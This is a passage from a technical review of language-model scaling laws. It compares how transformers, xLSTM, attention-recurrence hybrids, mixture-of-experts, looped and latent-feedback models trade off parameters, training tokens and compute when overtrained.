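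The training settings could also favour one architecture. Beck's group used a recipe developed for a 7-billion-parameter xLSTM for both architectures, although they adjusted some learning rates. The Evo researchers tuned the settings on transformers and reused them for the other architectures, lowering the learning rate only where training became unstable.

### Loss at the same training compute

Architectures could differ in level, exponent, curvature or the location of the optimum, and the evidence is strongest for a difference in level. Beck and colleagues found that xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer throughout the range of compute they tested, from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

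In their fits, a compute-optimal transformer with one billion parameters needs 22.8 billion tokens and 1.78 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, while an xLSTM of that size needs 16.4 billion tokens and 0.90 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Compute-optimal models of the same size have nearly the same loss in both architectures, so xLSTM reaches that loss with about half the compute. Roughly half of this reduction comes from needing fewer tokens and half from using less compute per token.

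Poli and colleagues found that hybrids with 25% attention had the lowest loss at every budget, below both pure Hyena models and pure transformers. Their new designs, some of which also use mixture-of-experts layers, had up to 20% lower perplexity than the best existing architecture at the same compute, equivalent to a reduction in loss of about 0.22 nats.

Much of a hybrid's advantage may come from spending less compute on attention. Poli's group trained with a context of 8,192 tokens, and their compute formula does not discount attention for causal masking. By this formula, attention takes 0.67 times as much compute as the layers' parameters in their 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, and 1.34 times as much in their 350-million-parameter one. With attention in only a quarter of the layers, these figures fall to 0.17 and 0.33, so a hybrid can train on more tokens with the same compute. If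 both architectures learn equally well from each token and follow the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, the extra tokens would lower the hybrid's loss by about 0.05 nats at either size, given 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

The order of the layers also affects loss. When Poli's group rearranged the layers of a 750-million-parameter hybrid with 50% attention, its perplexity ranged from 9.25 to 9.52, a loss difference of 0.029 nats. This is close to the penalty for training a model half the optimal size at that budget, which is about 0.030 nats by the corrected Chinchilla coefficients.

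Merrill and colleagues fitted the additive loss formula to each architecture. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every architecture, the data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The parameter coefficient A was nearly the same, at 70.1 for the hybrid and 71.8 for the transformer. If A and E were the same for both architectures, the hybrid would need about 44% fewer tokens than a transformer of the same size to reach the same loss.

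Measured in nats, this advantage shrinks with longer training because the data term shrinks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the difference in B changes the loss by 0.040 nats at 140 billion tokens (20 tokens per parameter) and by 0.017 nats at 6 trillion.

The hybrid's advantage in loss is less certain when the scaling exponents are free to vary. For a budget of 10²² FLOPs, Merrill's group predicts a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.14 nats in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 in the transformer's.

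They also compared different shares of attention at 160 tokens per parameter, well past the usual optimum. The table shows average bits per byte on a set of benchmarks (lower is better) for models with nominally one billion parameters.

| Architecture | Recurrent layers per attention layer | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | None | 0.682 |
| Hybrid | 1 | 0.674 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 0.669 |
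| Hybrid | 7 | 0.675 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | No attention | 0.677 |

The best share of attention is again 25%, with a different recurrent layer and different data. The hybrid's lead over the transformer shrinks with size, from 6.8% at 60 million parameters to 2.0% at one billion. Some of this lead may come from extra parameters, because the models have the same number of layers and the same width but not exactly the same number of parameters. The hybrid listed at 760 million parameters actually has over 900 million.

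The choice of recurrent layer can matter more than the share of attention. At one billion parameters, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers scored 0.770 and a pure Mamba-2 model scored 2.388. The pure model's score barely improved above 100 million parameters, which suggests a problem with the implementation or training settings rather than a general weakness of recurrence. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how a properly tuned Mamba-2 model would perform.

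### Why a hybrid might learn more from each token

Merrill and colleagues connect the lower B to what each architecture can compute. Under standard conjectures, transformers cannot track some kinds of changing state over long sequences, but Gated DeltaNet can. Recurrent models such as Gated DeltaNet, however, cannot recall arbitrary details from a long text. Some problems need both abilities. In one test, models had to follow a series of swaps between variables, then use a variable's final value to look up an entry in a list. With 64 swaps, the transformer was correct 64% of the time and the Gated DeltaNet model 81%, while the hybrid was almost perfect.

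To relate this to scaling, the researchers treat language as many separate tasks. The share of tokens involving the task of rank r is proportional to r^−(c+1), where c is a constant. A model learns a task after seeing T relevant examples, so after D tokens it has learned tasks down to a rank of about (D/T)^(1/(c+1)). The unlearned tasks add a loss proportional to (T/D)^(c/(c+1)).

If an architecture cannot represent a task exactly, it may need more examples to learn an approximation. That raises B but leaves the exponent on D unchanged. If transformers needed ten times as many examples as hybrids on a fifth of tasks, then with an exponent of 0.22, B would be about 13% higher for transformers, which matches the measured difference. Merrill's group stresses that the theory is highly simplified, and other explanations, such as more stable training, remain possible.

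### Whether the exponents differ

Beck and colleagues fitted loss as a simple power of compute at each ratio of tokens to parameters, following Gadre and colleagues.

| Exponent at each ratio of tokens to parameters | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 | 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Transformer | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 | Not listed |

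The scaling exponents of transformers and xLSTM change little as the ratio of training tokens to parameters rises, so each architecture keeps improving with compute at about the same rate when overtrained. The comparison ends at 550 tokens per parameter, so there is no transformer result to compare with xLSTM's at 1,100.

The transformer's slightly higher exponents are not evidence that it improves faster, because these fits leave out the irreducible loss. With that term missing, xLSTM's lower loss would produce some difference in this direction even if the true exponents were equal. The omission also makes both exponents much too small. In the fuller formula that Beck's group fitted to xLSTM, the reducible loss at a fixed ratio falls roughly as C^−0.08, nearly twice as fast as in the simpler fits.

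Merrill and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in exponents either. They still project that the hybrid's token saving grows with size, from a factor of 1.3 at one billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion. That growth is uncertain because the projection uses a separate set of exponents for each architecture, even though the experiments don't establish that they differ, and because it extends to models 70 times larger than any in the fit.

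The only reported difference in the rate of improvement comes from experiments on DNA, where Nguyen and colleagues found that perplexity fell faster with compute for Hyena and the hybrid than for the transformer. Their four compute budgets span only a factor of ten, which is a short range for measuring an exponent, and the transformer runs were sometimes unstable. The result is weak evidence of a difference even on DNA, and the text experiments do not support it.

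### Which architecture has the larger optimal size

The studies seem to disagree about the compute-optimal model size. Poli and colleagues concluded that compute-optimal hybrids are somewhat smaller than compute-optimal transformers and are trained on more data, while Beck and colleagues found that compute-optimal xLSTM models are larger.

Part of the disagreement disappears when the optimal model size is distinguished from how fast it grows with compute. Poli's group based their conclusion on the exponent *a* in N* ∝ C^a, which was slightly lower for hybrids. Beck's group also found a lower exponent for xLSTM (0.547) than for the transformer (0.575), but the optimal xLSTM was the larger model within their range of budgets. At 1.78 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, their fits give about 1.45 billion parameters for xLSTM and one billion for the transformer, with nearly the same number of tokens. If both trends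 continued, the optimal transformer would become larger than the optimal xLSTM at around 10²⁶ FLOPs, about 200,000 times the largest budget in those isoFLOP experiments.

Beck and colleagues attribute the larger size to recurrence needing less compute, which leaves more for additional layers or width. The same reasoning should apply to hybrids, though less strongly because they keep some attention. Poli and colleagues' different conclusion could come from the Hyena layers or the training settings. Their appendix shows that the optimum is sensitive to batch size. When they used larger batches only for models above a billion parameters, those models did worse and the fitted optimum moved towards smaller models.

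With the shared exponents, the coefficients from Merrill and colleagues imply that the compute-optimal hybrid has about 26% more parameters than the transformer at the same compute. However, the same coefficients put the optimum at 3.5 tokens per parameter for the transformer and 2.2 for the hybrid. The lowest ratio Merrill and colleagues tested was 10, so both optima lie outside their data.

When the exponents are fitted freely, *a* is 0.46 for the transformer and 0.49 for the hybrid, the opposite order from the other two studies. McLeish and colleagues found that *a* could vary by over 0.3 for transformers alone, depending on the analysis, so all of these differences are weak evidence that the architectures scale differently. There is better evidence that the optimal xLSTM is larger than the optimal transformer, because Beck's group measured this directly with isoFLOP curves.

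At 1.78 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a 400-million-parameter transformer is 2.5 times smaller than its compute-optimal size, while an xLSTM with the same number of parameters is 3.6 times smaller than its own. The xLSTM is therefore more overtrained, although its loss can still be lower than the transformer's.

Longer contexts widen this difference because they make the optimal transformer smaller. In Beck's fits, the optimal transformer at about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs is roughly a quarter smaller at the longest context than at the shortest. A given small transformer is therefore closer to the optimal size at long contexts, but only because attention makes larger transformers take more compute to train.

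### Whether hybrids tolerate a smaller size better

Poli and colleagues make the most direct claim about curvature. They report that, at every compute budget, perplexity rises away from the compute-optimal size in proportion to the share of attention layers. Hybrids had flatter isoFLOP curves than transformers, so the researchers concluded that hybrids are better suited to overtraining. If they are right, a developer who needs a small model could avoid part of the increase in loss by replacing most of the attention layers, without collecting more text.

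The result is hard to interpret. It is better read as a penalty that rises with the share of attention than as one strictly proportional to it. Strict proportionality would mean that pure Hyena, which has no attention, had no penalty, and that is impossible for a curve with a minimum. The researchers give no numerical slope and mention no error bars. They also used the same learning rates for every architecture at a given model size and did not adjust them for longer training.

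Measuring the penalty in perplexity also exaggerates the difference, because the same penalty in nats raises perplexity more when perplexity is already high. For example, a penalty of 0.05 nats raises a perplexity of 10 by 0.51 but a perplexity of 8 by 0.41. An architecture with a lower loss at every size would therefore seem to tolerate overtraining better even if its penalty in nats were the same.

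The compute used by attention in small models would explain little of the difference. Under the corrected Chinchilla coefficients at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, shrinking the model from 1.3 billion to 350 million parameters raises the loss by 0.071 nats for the transformer and by 0.068 nats for a hybrid with 25% attention. A clearly flatter curve would need another explanation, such as a difference in how the architectures learn or in how well the settings suit them.

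The difference between architectures looks larger in the DNA experiments. Nguyen and colleagues found the optimal model size at each compute budget, reduced it by a certain percentage and read the perplexity from the fitted isoFLOP curve. The transformer's perplexity worsened rapidly as models shrank below the optimal size, while Hyena and the hybrid were less affected. Poli's group writes in a figure caption in the related paper that transformers do not scale well when overtrained.

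However, Mamba also got worse more sharply than the hybrid, even though it contains no attention, so the share of attention cannot be the whole explanation. Mamba and the transformer were also the two architectures with unstable training. When a run was unstable, the researchers lowered the learning rate until it converged, and a poorly chosen learning rate can raise the loss by as much as overtraining does. The perplexities at smaller sizes come from fitted parabolas, so any errors in the fit would also affect the comparison.

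DNA also differs from ordinary text in having only four common tokens. Each carries little information, so the model needs many of them to cover a meaningful stretch of sequence, which makes attention inefficient. Inefficiency was not the transformer's only problem, because in tests with 7-billion-parameter models it remained substantially worse than the hybrid after the same number of training steps. These results support using a hybrid for single-nucleotide DNA models, but they are poor evidence about overtrained language models.

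Fitted loss formulas are another way to measure curvature. The table uses the exponents from each fit to compare a model a quarter of the optimal size with an optimal model of the same architecture. The last column shows the share of the small model's training compute that the optimal model would need to reach the same loss. A higher figure means the architecture needs less extra compute at the smaller size. The SK-Grid rows use the transformer runs of Videau and colleagues.

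| Runs | Formula | Share of attention layers | Compute an optimal model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues, transformer | Additive | 100% | 64% |
| Merrill and colleagues, hybrid | Additive | 25% | 66% |
| Merrill and colleagues, Gated DeltaNet | Additive | 0% | 68% |
| SK-Grid, transformer | Additive | 100% | 54% |
| SK-Grid, transformer | Free γ | 100% | 30% |
| Beck and colleagues, xLSTM | Free γ | 0% | 30% |

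Across Merrill's three architectures, less attention goes with a smaller penalty, as Poli's finding predicts. But the differences are tiny, and the confidence intervals for the exponents overlap widely. The fits also assume that the parameter and data terms are additive.

Beck's xLSTM fit allows for an interaction between model size and data, and its result is about the same as when the same formula is fitted to the SK-Grid transformers. The two projects used different data and recipes, so this does not prove that the architectures tolerate overtraining equally well, but it does show that a model without attention can also have a steep penalty. Changing the formula on the SK-Grid runs moves the estimate from 54% to 30%, far more than changing the architecture does in Merrill's fits. A convincing comparison would need to fit the same flexible formula to both architectures on matched runs.

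### A full-scale test at 800 tokens per parameter

Merrill and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid, Olmo Hybrid, to compare with Ai2's transformer Olmo 3 7B. The hybrid trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, or 790 per parameter, and the transformer on 5.9 trillion, or 870 per parameter. Both are heavily overtrained by the usual rule of thumb.

The comparison is not exact, because the hybrid is slightly larger than the transformer (7.0 billion parameters against 6.8 billion) and a few training settings differ. Olmo 3 also uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers. In the others, each token attends only to a window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with Gated DeltaNet and keeps the full-attention layers. The experiment therefore tests recurrence against short-range attention rather than full attention.

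The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. Results on other benchmarks were mixed at the end of pretraining:

| Benchmark group | Olmo 3, after pretraining | Olmo Hybrid, after pretraining | Olmo 3, after mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, after mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
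| Science questions | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Other multiple choice | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| Short written answers | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |

After mid-training, a later training stage on selected data, the hybrid outscored the transformer in all five groups, but it scored slightly lower on a held-out programming test (17.7% against 17.8%). On a long-context test at 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 when the researchers extended both models' contexts in the same way. A different extension method raised the hybrid's score to 85.0.

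Replacing the remaining attention layers would save more memory when the model is in use. Based on sizes listed by Merrill's group for a context of about 32,000 tokens, four Olmo 3 layers with shared keys and values need 176 MiB per user. The corresponding hybrid layers need 131 MiB, almost all of it for the one full-attention layer. Poli and colleagues found that the best share of attention falls from 25% to 10% if developers consider the size of this memory as well as training compute. Together AI reports that StripedHyena's cache is less than half the size of a similar transformer's, even when the transformer shares keys and values between heads.

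The 7-billion-parameter models also provide a check for weaknesses that appear only with very long training. Merrill's group fitted their loss formulas to models of up to about one billion parameters and 160 tokens per parameter, then predicted the losses of the larger models. If overtraining hurt transformers much more than the formula implies, Olmo 3 7B would have a much higher loss than predicted. Its loss was only about 0.006 nats higher than predicted, and the hybrid's was about 0.006 nats lower.

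These errors differ by 0.012 nats, about a quarter of the penalty that the corrected Chinchilla formula gives for a model of this size and budget. The difference could reflect a modest advantage for the overtrained hybrid, or the different learning-rate schedules used for the small and large runs. Comparing one model of each kind is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

The predictions were less accurate for Olmo 3 32B, which trained on only about 170 tokens per parameter and reached a loss about 0.03 nats lower than predicted. An additive formula would err in this direction if it underestimated how much more large transformers gain from extra text than small ones do. The penalty for choosing the 7-billion-parameter size would then be larger than the formula implies. A 32-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid trained on the same data would show whether the hybrid follows the same pattern.

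## Mixture-of-experts, looped and feedback models

Some architectures change how much compute or memory is used per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models store many parameters but use only a few for each token, looped models use the same parameters several times, and latent feedback adds computation during training. Whether such a design beats an ordinary transformer depends on how long both train and what the comparison holds fixed.

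### Capacity and cost per token

Huang and colleagues analyse latent feedback in a way that extends to the other designs. Suppose that a design performs like an ordinary transformer with v times as many parameters (its effective capacity), and that each training token takes c times as much compute. With the same training compute it sees only 1/c times as many tokens. In the additive loss formula, where P is the parameter term and Q is the data term, the loss changes by

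ΔL = P(v^−α − 1) + Q(c^β − 1) ≈ βQ ln c − αP ln v

At the compute-optimal point αP equals βQ, so for small changes the design helps only if v is larger than c. Longer training shrinks Q but leaves P unchanged, so extra capacity then lowers the loss more than the same percentage of extra text. For Llama 3 8B, the corrected Chinchilla coefficients give a parameter term of 0.173 nats and a data term of 0.031. One percent more capacity would lower its loss about five times as much as one percent more text.

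| Comparison with an ordinary transformer | Effective capacity v | Compute per token c | Expected result as training gets longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, same active parameters | Above 1 | About 1 | Ahead throughout |
| Mixture of experts, same total parameters | Below 1 | Below 1 | Ahead at first, then behind |
| Looped model, same compute per token | Below 1 | About 1 | Behind throughout |
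| Looped model, same stored parameters | Above 1 | Well above 1 | Behind at first, then possibly ahead |
| Latent feedback, same parameters | Slightly above 1 | Slightly higher than v | Behind at first, then ahead |

This is a simplification, because a design can also change how much a model learns from each token. The pattern would be stronger if model size and data interacted, because extra text would then help a small model even less.

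### How mixture-of-experts models work

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with several networks, called experts, and a router, a small linear layer that scores the experts for each token. The mixture-of-experts layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and combines their outputs. Routers tend to send most tokens to the same few experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven use.

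One model trained in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) has 32 experts in each layer and runs one of them per token. It has 5.0 billion parameters but uses only 321 million for each token, so a token takes about as much compute as in a dense model with 321 million parameters.

### Adding experts when memory is free

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied the share of inactive experts from 0 to 98% at training budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs. When total parameters were not limited, sparser models had a lower loss at every budget. The best sparse models had more parameters in total, used fewer per token and were trained on more text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern in new runs.

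Ludziejewski and colleagues trained more than 280 models and fitted a joint scaling law for dense and mixture-of-experts models. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the predicted compute-optimal dense model has 1.7 billion parameters and is trained on 9.7 billion tokens. With 32 experts, the optimum is 669 million active parameters and 24.9 billion tokens. Based on the fitted coefficients, a dense model would need about 2.9 times as much compute to match the 32-expert model's loss.

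The optimal ratio is about 37 tokens per active parameter with 32 experts and 6 for the dense model. At 10²² FLOPs, the ratios are 11 and 5. At the same high ratio of tokens to active parameters, a mixture-of-experts model is therefore less overtrained than a dense model, but how much less depends on the compute budget.

Relative curvature barely changes with the number of experts. An optimal dense model would need 70% of the compute to match the loss of a dense model with a quarter of the optimal active parameters. The corresponding figure is 69% for models with 8 experts and 68% for models with 32. However, the law adds separate terms for parameters and data, so it cannot capture differences in how strongly parameters and data interact.

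With active parameters fixed, the advantage of experts should last through long training. For models with one billion active parameters, the law predicts that using 32 experts lowers the loss relative to the dense model by 0.12 nats at 20 billion tokens, 0.13 at 200 billion and 0.12 at two trillion. The attention-recurrence hybrid in the previous section keeps less of its lead because its advantage is almost entirely in the data term, while experts lower both the data and parameter terms. In this fit, more of the gain from experts comes from the data term, so extra capacity explains only part of it.

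It is unclear whether adding experts also changes the scaling exponents. The fitted data exponent rises from 0.197 for dense models to 0.265 with 32 experts, but the data term's coefficient rises too, and the two increases can partly offset each other. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which more experts mainly change the constants.

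Very small models need more training text before a mixture of experts beats a dense model. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models with 10 to 300 million active parameters, usually on about 20 tokens per active parameter. At 50 million active parameters and above, even poorly configured mixtures of experts often beat the dense models, and loss kept falling until the experts' total parameters were 128 times the active ones. At 10 and 20 million active parameters, the mixtures always did worse than the dense models.

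Li and colleagues suspected a shortage of training text, so they raised the ratio to about 400 tokens per active parameter for the smallest models and 100 for the next size. The results then resembled those at 50 million parameters, where mixtures of experts perform better. One likely reason is that each expert trains on only part of the text. If a layer uses 1/64 of its expert parameters for each token, each expert trains on an average of about 3 million tokens in a run of 200 million. These results support using experts in overtrained models, but the models tested were thousands of times smaller than the largest released ones.

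### Adding experts when memory is limited

Every expert takes up memory even when it is inactive, so developers often have to limit the total number of parameters. Abnar and colleagues found that, at a fixed total size, loss is lowest at an intermediate share of inactive experts. The best share rises with total size and falls as the training budget grows. The main analysis and the appendix both report this fall, although one line in the paper's discussion describes a rise. Below about 500 million total parameters, dense models were best at most budgets. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments, also finds that larger models should use a smaller share of their parameters per token.

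At a fixed model size, a larger budget means more tokens per parameter, so the result suggests that overtraining favours denser models. However, Abnar's team aimed for compute-optimal runs and did not test heavy overtraining. Ludziejewski and colleagues reach the same conclusion for three common amounts of chip memory. The table gives the best number of experts according to their law, where 1 means a dense model. Memory includes the weights and a KV cache for 16,000 tokens.

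| Training compute (FLOPs) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The dense models in the lower left are heavily overtrained. By the paper's formulas, a dense model that fits in 24 GB has about 7 billion parameters, and 10²³ FLOPs is enough to train it on roughly 350 tokens per parameter. Its predicted loss is only 0.003 nats lower than that of a two-expert model, a difference smaller than the law's typical error of 0.004 nats on held-out runs.

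The next table shows the change at one size by applying the fitted coefficients to three models with about 1.1 billion total parameters each. The two-expert model has 709 million active parameters and the four-expert model has 426 million.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Tokens per parameter, dense | Loss, dense | Loss, 2 experts | Loss, 4 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 | 2.594 | 2.585 | 2.579 |
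| 3 × 10²⁰ | 41 | 2.489 | 2.487 | 2.489 |
| 10²¹ | 137 | 2.398 | 2.403 | 2.413 |
| 10²² | 1,370 | 2.273 | 2.289 | 2.313 |

At the lowest budget, all three models have too little training text, so using fewer parameters per token and training on more tokens helps. At higher budgets, more text helps little, and the dense model performs best because it uses all its parameters for every token.

Ludziejewski's team trained models of these three sizes and confirmed the first part of the pattern. With equal compute, the mixtures of experts had a lower loss even when the dense model was somewhat past its optimum. The later switch to dense models is an extrapolation, because the longest runs reached about 73 tokens per active parameter, while the four-expert model in the table would already need 275 at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The team warns that the law fits some heavily overtrained runs less well, so it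 limits its practical advice to eight experts.

Mixture-of-experts models look better again when serving compute is counted, because the two- and four-expert models need 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token than the dense one. If a developer spends a budget of 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs entirely on training, the law predicts a loss 0.03 nats lower for the dense model than for the four-expert one. If the same budget must also cover serving one trillion tokens, the dense model has only about a quarter of it left for training, and the four-expert model's predicted loss is 0.04 nats lower. Ludziejewski's example includes only 100 billion served tokens, which use a small part of its budget of 5 × 10²² FLOPs, so it understates the effect for popular models.

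Sparse and dense models with the same loss may not be equally useful. In Abnar's tests, such models did about equally well on most tasks, but the sparser ones did worse at reading comprehension. The researchers suggest that reading comprehension depends more on computation per token than on stored knowledge.

### Looped models

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token. This saves memory but no compute, because running one layer three times takes as many FLOPs as running three different layers once.

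Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what the repetition is worth. They trained 116 models that all perform 20 layers of computation per token but run the middle layers one, two, four or eight times. They then replaced the number of parameters in the loss formula with

N_eff = N_once + r^φ × N_rec

N_once is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N_rec is the number in the repeated layers, and r is the number of repetitions. φ would be 1 if repeated layers were as good as separate ones, and 0 if repetition added nothing. The fit gave φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53, so four repetitions make the shared layers worth about 1.9 times their actual size.

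In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four repetitions performs like an ordinary model with 580 million but takes as much training compute as one with a billion. When trained with equal compute, looped models had a higher loss than the ordinary transformer at every budget. The gap was 0.05 to 0.08 nats for four repetitions, and 0.061 for a pair of larger models trained on 47 billion tokens. That test reached only about 40 tokens per parameter for the ordinary model, so it is weak evidence about heavy overtraining.

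*Hyperloop Transformers* (Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim, 2026) tested longer training directly. Its smallest looped model has two opening layers, four middle layers that run three times, and two closing layers. The model does as much computation as a 16-layer transformer but has little more than half the parameters. The paper also tested hyper-connections. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running vector for each token. Hyper-connections keep several such vectors, four in this case, and use learned weights to read and update them. The Hyperloop model uses hyper-connections only after each loop, which adds about 0.2 million parameters.

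| Model | Parameters | Perplexity, 12.5B tokens | Perplexity, 100B tokens | Loss relative to transformer, 12.5B (nats) | Loss relative to transformer, 100B (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 238.0M | 14.65 | 12.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Transformer with hyper-connections | 241.0M | 14.55 | 12.16 | −0.007 | +0.001 |
| Looped | 135.5M | 14.85 | 12.56 | +0.014 | +0.033 |
| Hyperloop | 135.7M | 14.40 | 12.19 | −0.017 | +0.003 |

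The longer runs gave the transformer about 420 tokens per parameter. The looped model's perplexity was 0.41 worse than the transformer's, up from 0.20 in the shorter runs, and Hyperloop's lead over the transformer disappeared. Both looped designs lost about 0.02 nats relative to the transformer. Hyper-connections lowered the looped model's loss by about 0.03 nats in both the shorter and longer runs, so they don't explain the change. A more likely cause is that the looped models have fewer parameters.

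Capacity alone does not explain how much the gap grew. In the additive formula, a model with less capacity but the same compute per token would stay behind by a constant number of nats. With the interaction that Huang and colleagues fitted, the gap would grow by about a fifth between the two token counts, but the looped model's gap more than doubled. Looped models might learn slightly faster early in training, which would hide part of their disadvantage in the shorter runs. Tuning or random variation could also contribute, since the comparison covers only one model size and two token counts.

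The larger Hyperloop models also beat their transformer counterparts, which have one and two billion parameters. But Zeitoun and colleagues trained each size on only one amount of text, about 50 tokens per transformer parameter, so these runs don't show whether the lead lasts with more training.

Developers may still prefer Hyperloop when memory is limited, because after training on 100 billion tokens it nearly matches the transformer while using 43% fewer parameters. Rounding to 4 bits slightly reduces this benefit. After the shorter runs, rounding raised Hyperloop's loss by 0.019 nats and the transformer's by 0.014.

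Such a developer would otherwise train an ordinary transformer with the same small number of parameters, and longer training favours looping in this comparison. In Schwethelm's example, looping multiplies effective capacity by about 1.4 and compute per token by about 2.4. With these values in the full equation for ΔL and the corrected Chinchilla exponents, the looped model overtakes an ordinary one of the same stored size once the ordinary one trains on about 27 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter. With the exponents that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted to their own runs, the threshold is 57 times the optimum. Many released small models have ratios in this range, but serving the looped model would take 2.4 times as much compute per token.

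### Latent feedback

A transformer normally computes a final internal state for each token, uses it to predict the next one and then discards it. A latent feedback model also adds a transformed copy of this state to the next token's input:

uₜ = eₜ + W × norm(hₜ₋₁)

Here eₜ is the usual input for token t, hₜ₋₁ is the previous token's final state, and W is a learned matrix. During generation the previous state is already available, so each new token takes about as much compute as in an ordinary transformer.

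Training is harder because a transformer normally processes all the tokens of a text at once, before any final states exist. Huang and colleagues therefore run the model twice. The first pass produces approximate states, and the second uses them as feedback and updates the parameters. The extra forward pass adds about a third to the compute, but 15% of updates skip it, so training would take 1.28 times as much compute as an ordinary transformer. It actually took 1.20 to 1.27 times as much, because the first pass leaves out the output layer.

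The team tuned each design separately and compared the two at 60, 134, 271 and 778 million parameters, training on 12.5 to 400 unique tokens per parameter for one to four epochs. At equal compute, the latent feedback model trains for fewer epochs. The table shows how much compute the feedback model saves in reaching the same loss as a transformer of the same size, with ranges across the sizes tested.

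| Unique tokens per parameter | Budget of one transformer epoch | Budget of two epochs | Budget of three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | Transformer better | 8% more compute | 2–3% more compute |
| 50 | Transformer better | 5–9% saved | 15–18% saved |
| 100 | 2–6% saved | 15–18% saved | 23–25% saved |
| 200 | 16–18% saved | 28–32% saved | Not measured |
| 400 | 31% saved | 44–48% saved | Not measured |

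The two designs break even at about 75 unique tokens per parameter with a budget of one epoch, 33 with two and 12 with four. The break-even point falls because repeated text improves a model less than new text does, so the latent feedback model loses less by training for fewer epochs.

The largest savings correspond to small differences in loss. For the 134-million-parameter models with a budget of two epochs, latent feedback raised the loss by 0.011 nats at 12.5 unique tokens per parameter and lowered it by 0.018 nats at 400. At 400, the transformer would need almost twice the compute to make up those 0.018 nats, because its loss falls so slowly with further training.

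### Why latent feedback helps overtrained models

In the team's fitted law, latent feedback has the same effect as adding 10 to 19% more parameters, but it increases training compute by 20 to 27%. At equal compute, it therefore gives a higher loss near the compute-optimal point and a lower loss only when model capacity limits the loss more than the amount of text does. With v = 1.14, c = 1.23 and the corrected Chinchilla exponents, the equation for ΔL puts the break-even point at about 4.3 times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. If the optimum is 20 tokens per parameter, the break-even point is about 85, close to the measured 75. Some of this agreement is probably luck, since the coefficients come from different data and a different formula.

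If the developer can choose the model's size, an ordinary transformer with c times as many parameters is a better use of the extra compute than latent feedback. Huang and colleagues calculate that such a model, trained with the same FLOPs and the same unique text, would have a loss 0.006 to 0.012 nats lower in every case they fitted. But it would take c times as much compute to generate each token and need a larger KV cache. Latent feedback therefore makes sense when serving costs or memory have already fixed the model's size, which is also the usual reason for overtraining.

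Processing a prompt takes more compute than it does in an ordinary transformer, because the model has to go through the text several times to approximate the feedback. The team used four passes in its evaluations, although earlier work found that two or three come close to the exact result. A service with long prompts and short answers could therefore lose much of the saving.

The largest savings also come only from models with 60 and 134 million parameters. The team's law implies that savings grow with both model size and the amount of unique text, but testing that would require training models with billions of parameters on several hundred unique tokens per parameter.
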